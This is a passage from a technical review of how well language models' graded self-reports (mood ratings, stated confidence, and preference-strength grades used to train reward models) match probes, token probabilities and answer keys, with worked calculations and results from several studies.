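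The content of an injection is also partly accessible. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read a larger model's choices among nine concepts from a late layer. These choices carried up to 1.66 bits, far more than the 0.34 bits in Llama's comparisons of strength. A short list of names can therefore yield more information than a graded question, even about an injection that the model could not name unaided.

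### Ratings of moods

An injection is an artificial disturbance of known size. Researchers also ask models to rate states that arise naturally during a conversation, for example to assess a model's welfare, and nobody knows the right answer in those cases. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) checked such ratings against probes in *Don't Ask*.

Martorell and Bianchi generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Another model played the user, and the topics ranged from baking sourdough to another rejected job application. After each reply, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They removed each question and its answer before continuing the conversation, so that no rating could influence a later one.

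Each rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than the digit the model printed. If "5" has a probability of 70% and "6" has 30%, the rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.3. This preserves differences that the printed digit would hide. The most probable digit was often the same, and its entropy, a measure of how much it varied, was only 0.5 to 1.1 bits out of a possible 3.3.

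To build a probe for happiness, Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer about twenty neutral questions while instructed to be happy, then again while instructed to be sad. The probe is the direction in the activations that separates the two sets of answers, and a reply's score is its position along that direction. Two checks suggested that the probes worked. First, pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction made its replies sound, for example, happier or more interested to an outside model, which picked the right reply 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state. Second, when the researchers told a model mid-conversation to respond in the happiest way possible, for example, its reply scored higher on the matching probe than when they asked for the opposite. This held for all 32 combinations of model and state, though the difference was not significant in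 one.

On average, the models rated themselves happier, more interested and more focused by the tenth turn of a conversation, while the probe scores for all three states fell. Only impulsivity rose on both measures. These drifts could hide a closer match between ratings and probe scores from one turn to the next, so Martorell and Bianchi also compared the two after removing the drift.

| | Probe read before the question | Probe read after the question |
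|---|---|---|
| Combinations with a significant positive association | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Variance in ratings explained, in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |
| Variance in ratings explained, in all 32 | 1.0% | 8.4% |

The figures for all 32 combinations are the safer guide, because averaging only the significant associations makes them look stronger. If ratings and probe scores both follow bell curves, these figures imply that, of two moments in the same conversation, the one with the higher rating would also have the higher probe score 53% of the time before the question and 59% after it, compared with 50% by chance.

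Asking the model for a rating changed its activations a great deal. Martorell and Bianchi compared probe scores just before the model gave its rating with scores just before it answered the user's real next message, and found a median difference of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of the last reply instead of feelings shifted the scores just as much. Without a rating question, scores at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but scores taken after a question about feelings had a correlation of only 0.12 with those at the start of the next reply.

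Asking the models how they had felt while writing their last reply helped very little. An overseer therefore learns more from ratings about the model's state as it answers the question than about its state during the conversation, which is what she wanted to know.

Steering showed that the models use these directions when they produce a rating. Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations both ways along each state's probe. The rating moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations and significantly the wrong way in two. Averaged over models, ratings under the two pushes differed by 2.1 points for happiness and 0.9 to 1.0 for the other states.

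The researchers applied these pushes throughout the conversation and the question. In Llama 3.2 3B, they also tried pushing only before the question. This moved the probe scores for the reply by at least nine times their usual spread, but it changed the ratings of happiness, interest and impulsivity by 0.04 points or less, and the rating of focus by 0.81 points. A large push in almost any direction can also disturb a rating. In the two smallest Llama models, pushing along the probe moved the rating more than any of 20 random directions did in only four of eight cases.

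The ratings also did not reliably track the state in the question. Only 9 of the 32 were more closely associated with their own probe than with each of the other three, and chance would give 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the happiness probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. The models' ratings of themselves were also associated with their ratings of the *user's* mood, at 0.27 to 0.38. These ordinal reports depend on something inside the model, but often not on the state they are supposed to rate. A model may need to identify a state before it can rate its strength, in which case trouble identifying states would make both its ratings and its categorical labels less accurate.

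In an earlier version of the study, which was mainly about Llama 3.2 3B and used 40 conversations, the rank correlations between ratings and probe scores before the question were much stronger, ranging from 0.40 to 0.76. In the later version, which used more conversations, rebuilt probes and the correction for drift, the same model showed no association above 0.06 for any of the four states. It isn't clear which change caused the drop, so the results may depend heavily on how the probes are built.

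The weak association between ratings and the state before the question did not strengthen as models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, but the strongest current models are far more capable than these eight and may behave differently. Each probe is a single linear direction derived from models told to act happy or bored, so it may capture the tone of a reply more than any state a rating could describe. If so, a weak association would show only that ratings and probes measure different things, and the ratings could still be informative.

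When experimenters inject an emotion, they know the correct answer. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), the models had to identify the injection (pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing), say whether anything had changed, and rate its intensity. All three questions were about the same injection, as a fair comparison of naming, detection and rating requires. As a control, the models also judged the emotional tone of someone else's passage during the same injection, to measure how much the injection affected any judgement about emotion. The models did not report injected pain.

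### Numerical reports that models learn

Models do better when they have examples or training. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Ji-An and colleagues borrowed neurofeedback, a neuroscience technique in which people watch a signal from their own brain and learn to change it. They gave models sentences labelled with scores for how far the models' own activations lay along a chosen direction. The models learned from these examples in the prompt, without further training, to report the score for new sentences and to shift it on request. They did better when the direction had a clear meaning and accounted for much of the variation in their activations.

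A model might manage this without any access to its activations. If the high-scoring sentences are all about honesty, it can learn the rule from the text, as another reader could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) raises this objection to the results on control. It uses a stricter design, meant to ensure that success depends on access only the model itself has, and reports significant control in some settings, across four open models and three datasets. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), a different model could write the sentences, so that the first model could not raise its score by choosing sentences that suited its own activations. The remaining control was limited. Both studies test whether a model can change an internal state, and a model that does this poorly could still report the state accurately.

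In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to give particular weights to different attributes when making a choice, then asked the models how much weight they gave each one. A model choosing between flats, for instance, might learn to give size twice as much weight as price. The models reported their weights accurately. Further training on such reports made the reports more accurate, including for complex decisions that the models had not learned through fine-tuning.

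These reports are graded and each is about a named attribute, like the mood ratings, which failed. The researchers could check them because they knew the weights they had trained into the model. But a decision weight lasts and affects many choices, while a mood or an injected concept may last for only a few sentences, so this success may not extend to passing states.

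## Stated confidence: ranking answers versus giving a probability

Confidence is another graded report that a model makes about itself. It is much easier to check than a mood, because an answer key shows whether the model was right more often when it was more confident. A model that states its confidence in an answer also gives both kinds of report at once, since the answer is usually categorical, such as a name or the letter of an option, and the confidence is ordinal.

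### Ways to obtain a score

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model states a number or picks a phrase such as "highly likely", either along with its answer or in reply to a second request that includes the question and its answer.

Someone who can see a model's output probabilities can use the probability of its answer as a confidence score. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter, usually divided by the total for all valid letters. A longer answer has several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities tends to give longer answers lower scores, so researchers often take the geometric mean. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the score is its cube root, 0.71. In a variant called P(True), the model reads its own answer and judges whether it is true, and the score is the probability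 of the word "True".

Sampling does not require access to probabilities. If the model answers the same question ten times with some randomness and seven of the answers agree, the score is 0.7. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping answers by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread across the groups. The model can also compare two questions and pick the one it is more confident it answered correctly, and many such choices can be combined into a ranking.

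Token probabilities and agreement between samples are measurements of the model, not reports by it, but they are useful for checking its stated confidence. If they separate right answers from wrong ones and the stated confidence doesn't, the model had information that it didn't report.

### Scale and order

Suppose a model states 70% confidence on 100 answers, 80% on another 100 and 90% on a third 100, and gets 40, 50 and 60 of them right. Its calibration error is 0.30, which is very high, but it is right more often when it states higher confidence. A reviewer with enough marked answers can read 70% as 40%, 80% as 50% and 90% as 60%, and the error drops to zero. A correction like this, which never reverses the order of two ratings, is called monotone. One common method, isotonic regression, finds the step function that best fits the marked answers without ever decreasing.

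The correction does not improve the ranking. In the example, a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one in 59% of pairs both before and after the correction, counting ties as half. If the model had got 50 right in every group, the correction would turn every rating into 50%, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer can fix a poor scale using some marked answers, but no monotone correction can fix a poor ranking.

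*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures in four models. The researchers turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into a multiple-choice test with four options and gave each model 1,000 of the questions. In a separate request, they showed the model its own answer and had it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range. They fitted the corrections on a different 1,000 questions.

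| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, stated and corrected | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The correction fixed nearly all of the error in scale but did not improve the ranking. GPT-4o's stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 55% of pairs, compared with 75% for its token-based confidence. Converted to d′, stated confidence scores between 0.12 and 0.37, and token-based confidence between 0.47 and 0.94. This is strong evidence against the view that stated confidence ranks answers reliably even when the numbers are off.

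The very small calibration errors after correction are also less impressive than they look. The ratings only weakly rank correct answers above wrong ones, so the correction has to move most ratings close to the model's overall accuracy.

Raw token probabilities were also poorly calibrated, with errors from 0.24 to 0.39, worse than stated confidence in three of the four models. A correction reduced these errors to between 0.03 and 0.11. The advantage of token-based confidence over stated confidence here is that it ranks answers better.

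The size of that advantage is uncertain. On the separate questions the researchers used for fitting, the token-based AUROC was 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for Gemma, far above the figures in the table, and it is unclear why. SimpleQA is also unusually hard. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set of phrases with the same Gemma model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 there, close to the 0.75 of the average token probability. The ranking can therefore range from nearly worthless to respectable, depending on the set of questions.

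### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score penalises both failures at once. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Calculating reliability and resolution requires grouping the answers by stated confidence. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. It measures how well the groups separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy p and equals p(1 − p).

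In the earlier example, one model stated 90% on 50 answers and got 40 right, then stated 60% on another 50 and got 30 right. Its reliability term is half of 0.1², or 0.005, because only the first half of its answers was miscalibrated, by 0.1. The two groups' accuracies, 80% and 60%, each lie 0.1 from the overall 70%, so resolution is 0.01. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which makes the Brier score 0.205. The model that stated 70% every time has zero reliability and resolution terms, so its Brier score is 0.21. It does better on expected calibration error, but the first model rightly gets the better Brier score because it told its better answers from its worse ones.

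Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (October 2026) applied this split to Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They compared stated confidence, expressed in five phrases, with a probe and with agreement among ten samples. The figures below come from 842 questions for which they had all three measures.

| Signal | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
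|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence ranks first by calibration error but last by Brier score. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so assigning every answer a probability of 28% would have given a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improved on that by 0.031, while agreement between samples improved on it by 0.056 but took about ten times as much computation.

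Even the 0.031 may overstate how well stated confidence ranks answers, because Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and question set before pooling the results. After that step, a model that gave every answer the same rating would have a lower calibrated rating on the harder sets, and so would show some resolution without having ranked any answers.

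### Where the number comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might evaluate each answer as it writes it and look up the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found good evidence in Gemma for the second account. Their prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, and then a request for a rating, which ended in a colon. A model's activations at any token depend only on the text up to that token, so Gemma's activations at the line break could not have been affected by the request that followed.

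Adding a "high confidence" vector at the line break raised the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the same intervention worked best at layers 30 to 35. The researchers then copied the line break's activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Blocking the colon's direct access to the question and answer had no more effect than blocking its access to an irrelevant token. So the model seems to evaluate the answer just after it ends and retrieve that evaluation when it has to state a number. Mood ratings looked worse in this respect, because asking for them changed the activations they were supposed to describe.

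The stored evaluation contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Miao and Ungar (2026) report in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that the directions for calibration and stated confidence are at right angles in three open models. A model can therefore contain a usable signal about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

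That something else may be commitment. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave models a fifth option, to abstain, stated confidence helped to predict which questions each model would skip, even after they controlled for token-based confidence and question difficulty. For GPT-4o, adding stated confidence raised a measure of explained variation from 0.15 to 0.22. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up that also used abstention, reached the conclusion in its title. Stated confidence may therefore be a fair ordinal report of how firmly the model holds its answer but a poor one of whether the answer is right, which is what an overseer nearly always wants to know.

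### Grading the question instead of the answer

A confidence score can rank answers well even if it is based only on the question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show this with a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Each question has a difficulty drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the probability that an answer is right is one minus the difficulty. A program that uses only the question and reports this probability as its confidence has a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. But it assigns the same confidence to two contradictory answers to the same question.

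Xia and colleagues therefore also tested whether scores change when the meaning of the answer changes. For most of the ten methods they applied to 11 models, the scores hardly changed. This may also be part of why Gemma's stated confidence did so much better on TriviaQA than on SimpleQA. A rough sense of which questions are hard helps a lot when a set mixes easy and hard questions, but much less when nearly all of them are hard.

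Podolak and Verma (2025) also found, in *Read Your Own Mind*, that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence, while semantic entropy remained reliable. They mention the known problem that a model asked the same question twice may give answer A with 100% confidence and then answer B with 95%, which fits a model that is grading the question rather than its answer. Forcing DeepSeek to reason at length before it answered made its stated confidence much more reliable, even on simple factual questions. Podolak and Verma attribute this to the model exploring alternatives as it reasons, which sampling does by brute force.

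A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer that appears as its own message with its confidence in the same answer from the user. Overconfidence in its own answers is a problem for oversight, because those are generally the answers being assessed.

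### How the protocol changes the verdict

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found that whether stated or token-based confidence looks better can depend on the text that comes before the answer when its token probability is measured, a detail many papers do not report. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changing only that text.

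Token-based confidence had an average AUROC of 0.57 when measured after the bare question, well below the 0.70 of stated confidence. Its AUROC rose to 0.76, above that of stated confidence, when measured after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The better signal switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only switches too large to attribute to chance. Most of the change came from the instruction. Adding a request for a short guess to the bare question made the two signals perform almost equally well.

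Kumaran, Daw and colleagues read their token probabilities under the prompt that had produced the answer, which favours token probabilities. That is the natural choice, and the lead they found, 0.10 to 0.20, is well above the 0.055 that Kim and Kang found under the same condition. The choice of prompt therefore probably does not explain the whole lead, but the result does not establish that token probabilities rank answers better in general. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports that token-based confidence was better calibrated in preliminary tests, but also that the results of earlier comparisons varied with the model and the task.

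Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate without saying who wrote them. Stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it changed with how a correct answer was written. Models can therefore have an average AUROC of 0.70 across a whole question set and still have very little ability to judge a particular answer.

The confidence a model states depends on how it is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice to answer or pass. The rank correlations between the three were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, all below the minimum of 0.60 they had set in advance. The correlations were low partly because 87% of the numbers were 90 or above, and ratings that hardly vary cannot correlate strongly with anything. But the responses were also inconsistent. A right answer earned one point, a wrong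 one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering had a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. The models still passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated at least 90% confidence.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checks for response bias in the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash by fixing the answer, asking for the probability that it is *wrong*, and subtracting the reply from one. A model that says 90% to everything would appear 90% sure of an answer when asked whether it is right, but only 10% sure when asked whether it is wrong.

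A model may fail to give a usable confidence number at all. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. With one rewording of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a usable number in only 0.2% of its replies on a test of classifying film reviews. They also calculated the calibration error of token probabilities in two common ways, with and without dividing by the total probability of the valid answers. The results differed by 0.15 on average, which is about the size of the calibration error of DeepSeek-V3's stated confidence.

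### Comparing two questions

If models are bad at placing their confidence on a scale, they may do better at comparing their confidence in two answers. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang tested this in February 2025 on five leading models. They showed each model two questions with its answers and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. They paired each question with several others chosen at random.

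They then treated the questions as players in a tournament and turned the results into scores with methods such as Elo, the rating system used in chess, and Bradley-Terry, a statistical model that fits all the scores at once. In Elo, every question starts at 1,000. The expected chance that the eventual winner of a match would win is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((loser's score − winner's score)/K))

The winner gains K(1 − P) points and the loser gives up the same number. If K is 32 and the first match has P = 0.5, the winner moves from 1,000 to 1,016. If it is then matched with a question that has 816 points, its expected chance of winning is 76%, so a win adds only 8 points and a loss subtracts 24. Going through the matches repeatedly lets the scores settle, even when some choices contradict each other.

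Shrivastava and colleagues ranked answers by confidence, measured the accuracy of the top one, the top two and so on, and averaged the results. For example, if four answers in order of confidence are right, right, wrong and right, the accuracies are 100%, 100%, 67% and 75%, and the average is 85%. Over 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, comparison improved this measure by an average of 3.5% over direct ratings and 1.7% over a method that combined 15 sampled answers and ratings. Llama 3.1 405B gained most, at 6.1% and 4.9%, while GPT-4o gained 3.2% and 1.8%. Comparison did slightly worse than sampling only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

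The gain has two plausible explanations. A tournament spreads the questions over a fine scale, whereas direct ratings produced a huge number of ties, and in an earlier study GPT-4 had given a confidence of 0.9 to half of all questions. Comparison may also cancel out drift in the model's rating standard, as Thurstone's correlation term predicts. The result doesn't settle which explanation is right, because breaking ties would help even if comparing were no easier for the model than rating. It also doesn't show that the model judged its answers. The two questions in a match usually differ in difficulty, so the model could get many comparisons right by picking the easier question.

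Like Thurstone's scale, tournament scores have no zero point, so a reviewer still needs some answers marked right or wrong to find out whether the lowest-ranked tenth are mostly wrong or mostly correct.

These models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the tournament on newer ones. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) contains the nearest later test, which compared ways to get confidence scores for individual claims from Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Offering a claim and its negation as two options worked best, ahead of separate true-or-false questions, sampling and stated ratings from 0 to 10. The paired and separate versions both used token probabilities, so the difference between them is decent evidence that pairing itself helps. Pairing also avoids the problem of difficulty, because both options concern the same question. But the test paired two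 answers rather than two questions, and the models were small.

### Right answers with badly graded certainty

The conjecture is that models can rate things that they cannot name. The opposite is often true of confidence, where a model gives the right answer but rates its certainty inaccurately.

Some of this is unavoidable, because confidence based on noisy evidence is noisy too. With two options and a d′ of 1, even a model that graded its certainty perfectly by the gap between the two evidence values would grade a right answer above a wrong one in only 72% of pairs. GPT-4o picked the right option out of four on 64% of the SimpleQA questions, and its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75, so the process that chose the answer held a good deal of information about whether it was correct. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, so it conveyed hardly any of that information.

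Part of the explanation for Gemma may be that it had little information about whether its answers to these questions were correct. A probe on its activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, little better than the 0.53 of its stated confidence.

Models' stated confidence can far exceed their accuracy on hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, Karmakar and Chatterjee's five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On easier tests, the same models were not consistently overconfident.

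Training on confidence does not automatically help. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the score for a correct answer. The calibration error fell, but the AUROC did not rise. From an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. This happens because the training adjusts each possible rating in proportion to how often the model states it. A model that almost never says "30%" gets almost no feedback on when 30% would have been right, so it only moves its ratings among a few high values.

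To fix this, Wang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on a wide spread of ratings. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. After this step, five training methods improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks, with about the same accuracy. Developers who can retrain the model can therefore improve a poor ranking, but people who have to use the ratings as given cannot.

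## Preference strength ratings

Language model developers also collect graded reports about pairs of responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, chooses the better one, and often rates how much better it is, for example "slightly better" or "much better". The annotator can be a person or another language model, known as a model judge. Developers use these judgments to train reward models, which give each response a single number for its quality.

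An annotator chooses the response they prefer and grades the strength of that preference. With three grades for either choice, there are six possible answers instead of two, so an answer can carry up to 2.58 bits instead of 1. The grades add information only if they depend on the responses and not just on who is grading.

### Agreement on direction and on strength

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 graded pairs of responses, covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The scale runs from −3 to 3 with no zero, so annotators could not declare a tie.

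The published agreement is a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers calculated it after keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropping any pair where those three still differed by more than two points. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that this filter raised agreement on an earlier dataset from 0.489 to 0.843. The high figures therefore describe ratings selected for agreement.

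Weighted kappa also mixes direction with strength, because it penalises disagreements by the square of their distance on the scale. If two annotators call different responses "slightly better", the penalty is no larger than if they prefer the same response but one calls it "slightly better" and the other "much better".

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, reported the two kinds of agreement separately, though for app screens instead of text. Twenty professional designers each judged 600 pairs on a four-step scale. Two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and gave exactly the same answer 38.6% of the time. So when two designers chose the same screen, they also agreed on the strength of the preference 62% of the time. That is no better than chance, because about three quarters of all strength ratings were the weaker one, and designers who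 rated strength at random in those proportions would have matched 63% of the time.

The designers had very different thresholds for giving the stronger grade. One gave it in 0.17% of judgments and another in 93.67%. Averages over many designers were more informative than individual grades, since the types of screen with more agreement on the direction of preference also received more strong grades (a correlation of 0.77).

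The strength of a preference might predict how reliable it is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 73.9% of the cases they first graded "much better" and 58.6% of those they graded "slightly better", but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, found an apparently much clearer result in HelpSteer3, but the dataset's filter guarantees it. When two annotators preferred the same response with an average strength of 2 or more, a third always agreed with them, compared with 96% of the time for weaker preferences. The filter requires the three ratings to lie within two points of each other, so if two of them average 2 or more, the third cannot be negative.

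A grade can also be ambiguous. An annotator may choose "slightly better" because the gap between the responses is small or because she is unsure which one is better.

### Margins, weights and soft labels

A reward model trained only on which response annotators chose usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to Thurstone's law. If d is the reward of response A minus the reward of response B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Training on a pair where A won minimises −log σ(d), whose gradient pushes d upwards with magnitude 1 − σ(d). This gradient shrinks as σ(d) approaches 1, but at any given d it is the same for a slight preference as for a strong one.

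*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three older ways to make the loss depend on preference strength. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap d before calculating the loss, for example 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", so stronger preferences needed a wider gap. A weighted loss multiplies the loss by the strength, so a weight of 3 has the same effect as showing the model that preference three times. Soft labels treat strength as a probability, such as 95% for the top grade and 75% for a slight preference. These probabilities set targets for d of 2.94 and 1.10, the values at which σ(d) equals 95% and 75%.

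The table shows the push on d when it currently equals 1.

| Method | Slight preference | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Soft label of 75% or 95% | 0.02 | 0.22 |

With a soft label, the model has almost finished learning from the slight preference, while a margin keeps pushing the two responses apart.

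The gains from these methods have been modest. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model in three ways. On a standard test of reward models, it scored 91.5 when trained on choices alone, 91.5 with margins and 92.7 with weights. Khorasani and colleagues added margins to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In a comparison on 800 prompts, judged by a reward model, the version with margins beat the one without 54.8% of the time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 50.6% of the time for one with 1 billion.

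One number for "much better" may not suit every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues also trained a small network to set a scale for each prompt, and corrected for response length. The larger model then won on 65.3% of prompts, compared with 56.6% when they kept the length correction but used the same scale for every prompt.

### Learned cut points

All three older methods require someone to choose the numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues let the model learn them. They divide the line of possible reward differences into seven levels, from "B much better" through "about the same" to "A much better", using six cut points. These work like the criteria in a rating experiment. The probability that an annotator chooses a given level is:

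P(level) = σ(upper cut point − d) − σ(lower cut point − d)

Training adjusts the rewards and cut points together to maximize the probability of the annotators' grades. Suppose the cut points are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and d is 2.

| Level | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 1 − σ(1) | 27% |
| A better | σ(1) − σ(−0.5) | 35% |
| A slightly better | σ(−0.5) − σ(−1.5) | 20% |
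| About the same | σ(−1.5) − σ(−2.5) | 11% |
| B better, by any amount | σ(−2.5) | 8% |

The model would predict "A better". On HelpSteer3 validation data, such predictions were exactly right about 55% of the time and within one level about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%.

"Within one level" is a lenient measure because it often accepts three of the seven levels. In the example, "A better" has a 35% chance of being exactly right but an 82% chance of being within one level. A model can also score well without distinguishing strong preferences from weak ones. If it grades every preference as "better", it will be within one level whenever it gets the direction right and the pair is not a tie. Ties make up about 6% of the HelpSteer3 training pairs, so getting the direction right on 90% of the others would be enough to reach 85%.

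In HelpSteer2, more of the labels lie near the middle. Always answering "about the same" would be within one level on about 55% of pairs and exactly right on 22%. The learned model beat this by about 17 points on the first measure and 8 on the second. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained a reward model with margins and fitted cut points afterwards, it was exactly right on only 16.1% of pairs, worse than the constant answer. Rewards that rank responses well may therefore be a poor guide to how strongly people prefer one response over another.

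The method's advantage is less consistent on ordinary tests, which score only the direction of a preference. Across two benchmarks, two datasets and three base models, the best version of ordinal regression beat all three older methods in 7 of 12 comparisons. Afsharrad and colleagues also moved every training label one level up or down at random, without reversing any preference. One model's average on the first benchmark barely changed, from 84.3% to 84.6%, so precise grades evidently contributed little to that score.

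### What order alone cannot settle

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a training method that learns only which response is better for each prompt cannot always find the policy (the model's way of responding to all prompts) that its developer would prefer. This is true even if the choices between responses are perfectly consistent.

Suppose two versions of a coding assistant, P and Q, differ on two equally common requests. When asked for a script to delete old backups, P writes a safe one, while Q's sometimes deletes the newest backup. When asked to explain a function, Q is much clearer than P. Annotators prefer P on backups and Q on explanations. A developer whose customers store real data might value P's advantage at $50 and Q's at $1, and so prefer P overall. Another developer, who sells practice exercises with dummy data, might value these advantages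 at $1 and $2 and prefer Q. The annotators' choices are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only those choices must give both developers the same version, which will be the wrong version for one of them.

Grades would help if annotators called the safe script "much better" and the clear explanation "slightly better". But they would not settle whether one "much better" outweighs five "slightly better", because the grades have no fixed spacing. The proof covers only choices between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't show that annotators must supply numbers. Asking them which of the two improvements matters more would resolve this case, and their answer would still be ordinal.

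A Bradley-Terry reward model produces numerical scores from choices alone, but the scores reflect how consistently people choose, not how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people would nearly always reject both an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the two would appear to matter equally.

They therefore collected cardinal feedback, meaning numbers whose differences are meaningful. For more than 25,000 pairs, five labellers stated the most they would pay to get the better response. For some pairs, they valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Giving these values took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better response. Training then fits the difference in reward to the stated amount by minimising the squared error.

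In the most direct test, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, they chose the response they preferred and gave an amount for how strongly they preferred it. They then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials. Training on the choices alone, which cannot guarantee the right answer, did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials.

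The main objection to such scales is that people use them inconsistently, as the designers did with strong grades. Money has a natural unit, but the payments were hypothetical, and $5 may mean more to one labeller than to another. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences in generosity, but also any real difference in how important the labellers' pairs were. On a small shared set, they found about 67% "congruence" between labellers, a measure they do not define.

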